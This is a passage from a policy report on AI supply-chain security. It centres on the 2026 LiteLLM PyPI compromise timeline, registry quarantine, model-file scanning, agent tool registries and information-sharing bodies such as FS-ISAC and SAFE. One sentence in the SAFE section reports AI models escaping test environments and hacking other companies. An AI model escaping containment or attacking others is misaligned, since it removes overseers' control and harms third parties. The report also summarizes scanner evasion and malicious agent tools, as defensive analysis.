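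Another objection is that a legal requirement would produce many poor lists. The Hugging Face results support this, because a publisher could satisfy a badly written rule with placeholder text. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, add that many of the largest model developers treat their training data and model ancestry as trade secrets, so these fields would often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and make suppliers mark what is missing. CISA similarly wants suppliers to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. The insurer would then at least know what to ask the supplier about.

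Some companies also worry that a bill of materials would show attackers which vulnerable components a product contains. CISA says suppliers can restrict access to authorised recipients, as long as those recipients can still load the data into their security tools. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can search for vulnerable servers without a bill of materials, as they did with Langflow. The concern is stronger for software inside a company's network, which outsiders can't scan.

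Friedman and Leiserson support an eventual requirement but warn against imposing one before there is agreement on the contents. Otherwise, suppliers would have to produce a different version for each customer, and might fight the idea instead of helping to improve it. They count 48 fields in the G7 list, some too vague to fill in consistently. They propose starting with a duty to keep an internal inventory of software, models, datasets and tools that is good enough to assess new flaws quickly. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. Meanwhile, their model law would give officials 540 days to settle the minimum contents with industry and others, and another 180 days to write them into government purchasing rules.

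This order seems right, because an inventory is useful to the supplier even if nobody else sees it. Its main weakness, which Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, is that customers would have to trust that the inventory exists and ask each supplier separately about each new flaw. If attackers exploit a flaw within a day, the answers could easily come too late.

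## Warning about malicious packages and models within hours

An effective response to a malicious component depends on how quickly the registry stops downloads and how soon everyone who installed the bad version hears about it. An embargo doesn't help because the attacker already knows about the component, and there is often nothing to fix because the previous version still works.

The best-documented case in AI is the compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to different model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

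### From upload to advisory

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, raised the alarm. McMahon's laptop had frozen that morning, and after restarting it, McMahon asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why. Claude at first attributed the freeze to a runaway process of its own, but after 27 minutes it traced the problem to LiteLLM.

The times below are in UTC. They come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and three database entries: OpenSSF's *mal-2026-2144* (2026), PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) and GitHub's *GHSA-5MG7-485Q-XM76* (2026). OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. PyPA maintains the advisories for Python packages.

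| Time | What happened | Since first upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 | 0 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | 13 min |
| 10:58 | McMahon's laptop installs 1.82.8 | 19 min |
| 11:15 | Time stamp of OpenSSF's automated analysis, which rates 1.82.8 malicious | 36 min |
| 11:58 | McMahon emails PyPI | 1 h 19 min |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning | 1 h 23 min |
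| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM | 2 h 32 min |
| 16:15 | PyPA publishes its advisory | 5 h 36 min |
| 22:11 | First report enters OpenSSF's shared record | 11 h 32 min |
| 25 March, 14:25 | GitHub publishes its advisory | 27 h 46 min |

Suppose the insurer's contractor rebuilt the chatbot at 12:30 and the build fetched the newest LiteLLM. A scanner that reads PyPA's advisories could have warned the insurer 3 hours and 45 minutes later. One that relies on GitHub's would have taken nearly 26 hours, and by then the attackers could have been using the insurer's keys for a day.

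### How long the bad versions were available

Published figures for how long users were exposed to the LiteLLM compromise differ by more than a factor of four. LiteLLM gave about 40 minutes, a figure Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeated on the maintainers' behalf in *Security Townhall Updates*. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gave 46 minutes and put the quarantine at 11:25. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gave about three hours.

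PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is almost certainly right. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its times agree with the independent evidence. It puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, the minute McMahon emailed. The two shortest figures can't be right, because McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 to check it was still there.

Snyk also put LiteLLM's normal download rate at 3.4 million a day, or about 2,360 a minute. Multiplying this rate by the length of the exposure gives a quick but poor estimate of the damage.

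| Basis | Minutes | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM's window at Snyk's rate | 40 | 94,000 |
| FutureSearch's count for its own window | 46 | 46,996 |
| PyPI's count of the bad versions | 152 | over 119,000 |
| PyPI's window at Snyk's rate | 152 | 359,000 |
| Snyk's window at Snyk's rate | 180 | 425,000 |

The true count is about a third of what Snyk's rate predicts for the same period, mainly because many projects request a fixed version and never received the malicious ones. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version. It also uses a lower normal rate, about 1,700 a minute. FutureSearch's count is useful but covers less than a third of the exposure.

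The number of victims may be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads, because one build server can download a package many times a day and one download can end up on many machines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads, so it would need a clear explanation before anyone relied on it.

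LiteLLM cautiously told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check. But it also published two community scripts that search a company's build records for the bad versions, and as supplied, both used the wrong window and covered builds only up to 12:44. A company that changed only the date in the scripts would have missed the last 27 minutes of the exposure, including any build that started at 13:00.

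### The five days before

The attackers got LiteLLM's token through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run on their code before each release. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how they moved from one project to the next. Each break-in gave them credentials they could use for the next. They published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March, took over dozens of packages on the JavaScript registry npm over the next few days, and reached the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. They compromised LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a package for phone services, on 27 March.

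On 23 March, someone warned on a public security mailing list that the attack was still going on and that the extent of Trivy's compromise seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, quoted this message the next day when reporting that LiteLLM had also been compromised.

LiteLLM didn't act on the news in time. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's release process installed the newest Trivy on every run, without pinning a version or checking the file. The maintainers could have stopped the attack at any point in those five days by removing Trivy and then replacing every credential it could have read. They would have needed to remove Trivy first, because any new token would have been just as exposed while the compromised version was still running.

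LiteLLM's customers had even less chance of seeing the danger. Makers use Trivy while building a product, so a bill of materials would not normally list it. The insurer would not have found Trivy by checking its own bill of materials.

PyPI warned maintainers more actively in another campaign, in which attackers stole publishing tokens from projects' automated workflows on GitHub. It cancelled the affected tokens and told the maintainers, although it had no sign that anyone had used the tokens on PyPI. The Trivy case was harder because nobody had a full list of the projects that ran it. But many open-source projects keep their release scripts in public, so PyPI, GitHub or Aqua Security could have searched them for Trivy and emailed the maintainers. Some of those emails would have gone to projects that had run only a clean version, but changing a token unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience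 compared with what happened to LiteLLM.

### Finding malware before a victim does

Automated analysis may have come well before the first human report. OpenSSF uses software to run new packages and monitor what they do, and its result for LiteLLM is time-stamped 43 minutes before McMahon's email. It is unclear whether anyone saw the result at the time, and it entered the shared record only on 26 March. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) claims that the company's tools detected and blocked the bad versions within seconds, which would have protected only Sonatype's customers.

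If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM at 11:15, the exposure would have lasted 36 minutes instead of 152. At the average download rate for the bad versions, that would have prevented about 91,000 of the 119,000 downloads.

The case against automatic quarantine is that false alarms break working software. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. A scanner that wrongly flagged one file in a thousand would stop about 11 harmless releases every day. That is roughly 3,900 a year, nearly twice the number of malware reports PyPI handled in 2025. PyPI has one full-time employee for this work.

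PyPI's compromise is to let people trigger the quarantine. It gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers and automatically quarantines a project once the reports carry enough weight. This is how it stopped the malicious Telnyx versions, though not especially quickly. Telnyx was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM, and more than half of that time came after the first report. A system like this still has to wait for enough people to look. It would make sense to count a good scanner's result as one of the reports for widely used packages, where an hour's delay does the most harm.

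### What a registry can do

Quarantine is fairly new. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how administrators can mark a project as potentially harmful and prevent people from easily installing it. A quarantine is easy to reverse, unlike a deletion, so administrators can act on a credible suspicion and investigate afterwards. LiteLLM's quarantine was over by 20:15, once the bad versions were gone.

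PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first report, which is fast by its usual standards. In 2025 it closed 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM through a button on its page, which helped PyPI act sooner. A malicious package with few users might attract only one report and stay available much longer, though it would also do less damage.

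Quarantining a package in the registry doesn't remove the copies people already have, and only the users can remove those from their machines. Installers keep recent downloads on the computer, and companies often run their own mirror of the registry. McMahon set off the malware again later that day by reopening a code editor.

### Telling the public

A project's own pages are unreliable when an attacker controls a maintainer's account. Someone opened an issue about the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but by 13:03 the owner's account had closed it as "not planned" and hundreds of bots were filling it with junk, according to a running update in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

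Until PyPA's advisory appeared at 16:15, the main public warning was a blog post from FutureSearch, a company that most LiteLLM users had never heard of. FutureSearch wrote and published the post in about three minutes with Claude's help and shared it on Reddit. Some people were unsure whether to believe such reports. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on the Python discussion forum, one user asked for help confirming them. The user had seen only the older version 1.82.6 on LiteLLM's page and wondered if PyPI had undone the change.

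A short notice from PyPI when it quarantined the package would have addressed this. The notice would have needed only the package name, the suspected versions and advice to stop installing them. The full advisory, with the details investigators need, could still have come three hours later.

### The shared record of malicious packages

Registries often remove malware without telling anybody. OpenSSF gives this as the reason for its Malicious Packages repository, a public record of reports from many sources. The repository covers packages whose names imitate popular ones and genuine packages that attackers have taken over, as happened with LiteLLM, but not ordinary vulnerabilities.

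Each entry has an identifier that starts with MAL and uses the same format as OSV, the open-source vulnerability database. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains that this lets existing scanners look up malware the same way they look up vulnerabilities. Other tools check a package before installing it. For example, Datadog's free Supply-Chain Firewall blocks known malicious packages when a developer tries to install them from PyPI or npm.

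OpenSSF's record of malicious packages began in 2023 with more than 15,000 reports. GitHub used to publish malware advisories only for npm, based on its own detection. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, extending that detection to other registries would have taken years, so GitHub now imports OpenSSF's record and covers eight registries. This is a good reason to share one record, because GitHub's alerts reach far more developers than OpenSSF could by itself.

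The record's weakness is that reports can arrive too late. The first LiteLLM report was entered nine hours after PyPI had stopped the downloads, so a tool that relied on the record would have prevented almost no installations during the attack. Such a tool would still be useful for finding malicious copies in caches, mirrors and finished products, where they can survive for months. To prevent installations too, the record would need provisional entries within minutes of an alarm and a quick way to withdraw them if the alarm was false.

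### Replacing what the attackers took

The victim has to take the last step, which is replacing any credentials that may have been stolen. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or run a bad version to treat all credentials on the machine as stolen, including cloud keys, database passwords and model provider keys. The insurer might have to replace dozens of keys, and replacing some of them carelessly would stop the chatbot.

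Datadog therefore recommends starting with the credentials that can do the most further damage: those that can publish code, control the build system, read shared secrets or create new servers. If the affected company used the machine to build software for others, it also has to check what it released from there, since its customers may be the next victims.

Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for AI agents. Staff noticed quickly and put the exposed keys on a list to cancel, but forgot to cancel this one. An attacker used it on 10 October, more than four months later. The system contained a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

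The attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen at 13:23. The copies on Docker's registry stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the employees who had access.

The safeguards LiteLLM added after the March attack didn't help in October. FutureSearch had argued that the March attack would have failed if LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts releases only from a project's approved workflow. LiteLLM then adopted it, but in October its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so the release looked genuine. The official Docker image, which had been safe in March, was also malicious. Checks on where a release comes from are still worth having, but they can't replace a fast warning.

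### Scanning model files

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results next to them, but it generally leaves flagged files available for download. This is much weaker than quarantine and helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues found thousands of flagged models still in use in public code.

The caution is needed because malicious models are rare. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitored more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. A scanner that caught all 91 but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless models would raise about 7,050 false alarms, and only 1.3% of its warnings would be real. Developers soon learn to ignore such warnings. The true number of malicious models is probably higher, since any search misses some, but even with ten times as many, most of the warnings would be false.

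Scanners also miss attacks designed to evade them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested existing scanners on files in the unsafe pickle format. It found 133 Python functions that an attacker could misuse in a model file, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. These were deliberate attempts at evasion, so scanners may miss cruder malware at a different rate. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that a stranger's model is safe.

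Most users would do better to refuse pickle files altogether. Formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and can't carry a program. This wouldn't catch a backdoor in the weights themselves, which file scanners can't detect either, but it prevents the kind of attack that can steal a company's keys in seconds.

### Agent tools

LiteLLM was installed automatically on McMahon's machine that morning. The code editor Cursor restarted a plugin that gives AI models extra tools, and the plugin fetched the newest LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. Agent tools often download packages afresh each time they start, so a bad release can reach a developer's machine within minutes. LiteLLM is also a component of well-known agent frameworks such as CrewAI and OpenHands, according to Integrity360.

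FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM directly. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. A company can pin the LiteLLM version in its own product, but this doesn't protect people who install a plugin whose maker left the version unpinned.

The registries for agent tools are newer than PyPI, and some have started badly. In early 2026 the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, a registry for the AI agent OpenClaw, and reported that 341 (12%) were malicious. That rate is far higher than Hugging Face's, though a new registry with little screening is an obvious target, and later checks may have lowered the rate.

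An agent tool can also become malicious in a later version. Early versions of postmark-mcp, which let AI models send email, were harmless. In September 2025 its maker released a version that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address, and about a week passed before Koi Security exposed it. Screening a tool only when it first enters a registry would not have caught this. Registries need to check every new version and be able to disable malicious ones for people who already have them.

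### Waiting before installing a new version

If bad versions usually stay available for only a few hours, users can avoid most of them by waiting. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", in which the user sets the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Waiting even one day would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and the one on Telnyx.

Waiting also delays good updates. Attackers began looking for vulnerable Langflow servers about 20 hours after its advisory. A company that delayed the fix for three days would have stayed exposed for another 52 hours. PyPI therefore advises companies to combine the wait with a vulnerability scanner, so that security fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update packages automatically, already exempt security fixes by default. This exemption only works if the fix has an advisory, and attackers could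 exploit it if they learn to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix.

Waiting three days to install a new version can help even if everyone does it, because victims aren't the only people who can discover malware. If they were, the malware would simply spread on the fourth day, which is a common objection to waiting. McMahon was a victim, and noticed the malware because a mistake by the attackers froze the laptop.

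A rough calculation suggests that the objection is weak at present. The first report came after 79 minutes and about 62,000 downloads, assuming the average download rate. If discovery always took that many downloads, and 90% of the people who normally take the newest version waited, the first report would come after 790 minutes, or about 13 hours, and a three-day wait would still protect them. If 99% waited, it would come after five and a half days, and three days would be too short. The early users would be no worse off in total, because about the same number would install the malware before somebody noticed.

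Scanners make waiting more effective because they examine a new version whether or not anybody installs it. But waiting offers little protection against malware that does nothing unusual for its first few days, and a three-day wait would not have stopped postmark-mcp. As more people wait, attackers will have more reason to delay their attacks.

Attackers could also have tried to get around the wait by adding a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. PyPI closed this route in July 2026 by rejecting new files for any release older than 14 days, according to PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted in Willison's *A quote from Seth Larson* (2026). Larson said nobody is known to have abused the gap. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that the idea dated from January 2024 and that the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks revived it. Before adopting the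 rule, PyPI checked how many projects it would disrupt and found that only 56 of 15,000 had added a file for the latest version of Python to a release more than 14 days old.

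## Sharing among companies in closed groups

Some LiteLLM users doubted the first public warnings because they didn't know who had written them. A company is more likely to act on a warning from a group it already belongs to, and it can speak more openly there than in public. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are groups of this kind for companies in the same sector.

FS-ISAC, the ISAC for finance, began in 1999 and is one of the largest. Its *Year in Review 2025* reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, and FS-ISAC puts their combined assets at $100 trillion. Insurance companies can join, so the insurer with the chatbot could be a member.

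### What FS-ISAC does with a report

Suppose the insurer's security team finds the malicious LiteLLM on a build server and sees it sending keys to an unfamiliar web address. The team posts the address and the file's hash on FS-ISAC's sharing platform. Analysts check the report, remove anything that identifies the insurer, add what other members have seen and send it out. Other members, including the insurer's competitors, can then search their own records for the same address without learning whose keys the attackers stole.

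In a serious incident, FS-ISAC holds a Rapid Response Call within hours of the first announcement. It also runs a programme that lets large suppliers, such as Akamai and Google Cloud, speak to the whole sector during an incident, according to FS-ISAC's *Join our Community*. A model provider could use this programme to warn thousands of banks and insurers at once.

FS-ISAC also runs exercises. In one, staff spend a few hours a day responding to a simulated attack and then compare their response with anonymous results from other firms. FS-ISAC charges banks and other deposit-taking institutions $175 each to take part. A firm could use an exercise about a compromised AI gateway to check whether it knows which keys to replace first.

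Annual dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges by criteria such as assets and revenue. The dues also determine what a member gets.

| Tier | Logins to the sharing tool | Regional threat calls, twice a month | Automated data feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (lowest) | 4 | No | Costs extra |
| 4 and 5 | 10–25 | Yes | Costs extra |
| 1 to 3 | 50–100 | Yes | Included |
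| S (highest) | Unlimited | Yes | Included |

Firms in the lowest tier have to pay extra for a feed that works without anyone reading it, although they probably have the fewest security staff and so would gain the most from it.

### How far a message may travel

Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol to show members whom they may tell about an alert. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

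| Label | Who may see the message |
| --- | --- |
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but FS-ISAC's members also sign agreements that bind them to its sharing rules.

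These labels suit a sector whose members mostly need to protect themselves. They work less well for AI components, because the person who can fix the problem is often outside the group. If a bank labelled its LiteLLM report Amber, the insurer could warn its own staff but not LiteLLM's maintainers. The insurer would probably also need permission to tell the contractor who built its chatbot. The bank could avoid this by putting the package name and the bad versions in a Clear message and keeping the details of its own break-in for a separate Amber one.

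### Formats that machines can read

FS-ISAC's feed uses common data formats, so a member's security software can act on an alert directly. STIX is a standard format for describing threats. A STIX message about LiteLLM could contain the hash of the malicious file, the address that received the stolen keys, and a link from both to a description of the malware. TAXII is the protocol for sending these messages between computers. A firewall that reads the feed can block that address within seconds. FS-ISAC also supports MISP, an open-source sharing platform with its own format.

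Sharing indicators such as file hashes works for malicious components, because every victim of the same version receives the same file, but it works badly for model flaws. Version 2.1 of STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, has no dedicated type for a trained model or a prompt, although organisations can define their own. Even with a suitable type, blocking the exact text of a hidden instruction would achieve little, since an attacker can reword it. Sharing a collection of attacks that each recipient can run against its own model would be more useful.

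### Whether membership reduces harm

The published evidence that FS-ISAC prevents harm consists mostly of members' stories. One member used two reports about fraudulent North Korean IT workers to identify someone who had applied for 12 jobs at the firm. Another learned of a supplier's data breach through FS-ISAC and acted before the news appeared online. A third used FS-ISAC's fraud guidance to stop attacks that had cost clients six- or seven-figure sums each.

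These stories make it plausible that membership helps, but they can't show how much. FS-ISAC chose them, and it has no reason to publish cases in which an alert came too late. A simple comparison of members and non-members would also mislead, because a firm that pays to join an ISAC probably takes security more seriously in other ways.

Other figures measure activity. FS-ISAC counted about 5,000 in-person and 68,000 online attendances at its events in 2025. RH-ISAC, which serves retailers and hotels, reported nearly 20,000 shares that year and said that 59% of its members actively shared intelligence. The other 41% may be free riding or may have had nothing to report. Neither ISAC's figures show how many members changed anything because of an alert.

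Recording when each alert went out and what members did next would be more informative. In the LiteLLM case, FutureSearch published its warning at 12:02. If an ISAC had checked it and alerted members at 12:32, they would have known 3 hours and 43 minutes before PyPA's advisory. About a quarter of the bad downloads were still to come at 12:32, assuming a steady rate, because PyPI quarantined the package 39 minutes later. Most of the benefit would therefore have been extra time to replace stolen keys.

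### Two ways to pay for an ISAC

The Multi-State ISAC serves US state and local governments, including many small towns and school districts. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it, and federal funding kept membership free for years. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million of this funding, and on 30 September it let the agreement end. The ISAC then began to charge for membership.

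The loss fell on organisations that struggle to manage alone. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. In the Center's pilot with OpenAI, state and local governments will use the company's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) describes the aim as better cyber resilience. The pilot could help a town work through the alerts it receives, but the town still needs somebody to send them.

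The large telecom companies can afford their own group. In May 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo launched the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC. McCann (2026) explains in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* that it builds on COMM-ISAC, in which companies and government agencies have worked together since 1984. The security chiefs of the eight founding companies form the first board, and Valerie Moon, a former senior official at CISA and the FBI, is executive director.

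Eight companies with similar networks can probably trust one another more easily than 5,000 can, and a change in the federal budget is less likely to close their group. But such a group mainly protects its members. A town that stops receiving alerts from the Multi-State ISAC gets nothing from C2 ISAC unless C2 ISAC's members decide to pass a warning on.

### Four plans for AI

Governments, AI developers and software companies have proposed or started several groups for AI. Two of them have the same name.

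| Group | Scope | Members | Host | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government AI-ISAC | AI security threats to critical infrastructure | Not settled | US Department of Homeland Security to lead | Planned, with no announced launch |
| Private AI-ISAC | AI threats and misuse in all sectors | No public list at launch | International Association of Certified ISAOs | Launched October 2025 |
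| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities unique to the most advanced models | Six US companies | The Forum, an industry non-profit | In use since 2025 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Security incidents and near misses across the whole AI system | Proposed by an alliance of more than 100 organisations | Linux Foundation | Draft open for comment |

The US government announced plans for an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that the government also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups.

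The White House has since turned to other arrangements. In July it set up a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services can share vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later, CISA, which had been working on the AI-ISAC, was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts said in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

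At the end of November the task force was still discussing how AI developers and infrastructure operators should share information about incidents, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). Sixteen months after the Action Plan, there is no government AI-ISAC to receive companies' warnings.

The private AI-ISAC has no formal connection to that plan. In its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), it promises intelligence sharing and round-the-clock response tools but names no member companies. Its offices are in an education centre at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, but that doesn't make it a NASA body. Once the government's version exists, people could easily send a report to the wrong organisation because the two share a name.

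### What the largest developers share

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, such as a group trying to break into model developers. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making biological weapons. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had published.

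In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Through the agreement, the Forum has also developed test data and guidance for prompts that could be used for either legitimate research or an attack.

This is progress, since Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors. But the update doesn't give the number of reports, the time they took to reach other members, or any examples of flaws that members fixed as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, and a commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that this makes it impossible to tell whether and how the Forum will enforce it.

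The agreement's scope is also narrow. It is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, so a hidden instruction that gets an insurance claim approved might not qualify. The compromise of LiteLLM probably would not either, because stolen publishing tokens are not unique to advanced models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, but will start with other developers of frontier models rather than the businesses that use them.

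### What SAFE would add

SAFE covers more of the supply chain. Its scope includes models, safeguards, agent tools, the software that runs them, and their suppliers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped draft the proposal, which appeared on 4 August 2026. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA started. Techzine reports that NVIDIA is stepping back so that the alliance can have the Linux Foundation as a neutral host.

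The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, Cybersecurity Dive reported. SAFE could then turn the lessons into tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other companies.

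These deadlines suit learning better than early warning. Attackers compromised Trivy on Thursday 19 March 2026 and LiteLLM on Tuesday 24 March. A member that discovered the Trivy attack the day it happened and took the full four business days would have reported it on 25 March, one day too late to warn LiteLLM. The 72-hour rule would have been fast enough, but LiteLLM used Trivy as free software and might not have counted as a customer. SAFE would need a separate rule for attacks that are still spreading, with a deadline in hours.

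OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance. Without them, the exchange could learn about their models' failures from victims and users, but not from the companies themselves, which have the best records. SAFE is still a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments.

### A new body or the existing ones

The ISAC for the information technology sector, IT-ISAC, thinks the government's AI-ISAC is unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, exchange information through a national council and know how a threat affects their own sector. The government can already give these ISACs any intelligence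 it has about AI threats.

This argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A bank that receives a fraudulent call in a cloned voice needs advice about payments and identity checks, which FS-ISAC can give better than a group of AI specialists. The argument is less convincing for flaws in AI components. The same flaw in an inference server could affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day, and each sector's ISAC would need someone who understands the software. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the government using existing ISACs.

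In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker and colleagues argue for dedicated sharing channels. They say that a few private labs face attacks by governments that no company can handle alone, and that attacks using AI threaten many other sectors, so sharing has to extend well beyond the labs. The experts they consulted ranked information sharing second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. For cost-effectiveness, they ranked a public collection of trusted security tools and guidance first and incident response plans third.

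Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for a company that sells AI security services and could profit from some of the recommendations. They don't list information sharing among their examples of these, so this is a smaller concern here than for their proposals on audits. The bigger limitation is that the ranking comes from just over 20 people and doesn't show who should run the system, since someone could rank sharing second and still want IT-ISAC to run it.

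The largest developers also prefer to build on existing channels. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than starting new institutions, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had argued in May that developers would benefit from working with cybersecurity experts, whose methods for sharing threat information are more mature.

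A report covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) called for making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. That would give AI developers an official counterpart in government, but most companies that run AI components would still belong to another sector.

A reasonable compromise would be for one team of AI specialists to check each report once and send the result through the existing ISACs. The team could sit inside IT-ISAC or a new body. FS-ISAC would add what banks need to know, and the health sector's ISAC would do the same for hospitals. This would save each sector from hiring its own experts on inference servers.

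### How aviation learns from near misses

All these groups deal mainly with attacks and flaws already recognised as serious. SAFE is also meant to collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent.

The history of that system shows why near misses matter. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

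The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976. The FAA still pays for it. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if something is unclear, and remove the names before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

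Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

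A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence for penalties, except when they involve accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report accidents to the system, and other investigators handle those, although the Linux Foundation describes the system as a way to respond to flight accidents.

### Whether this would work for AI

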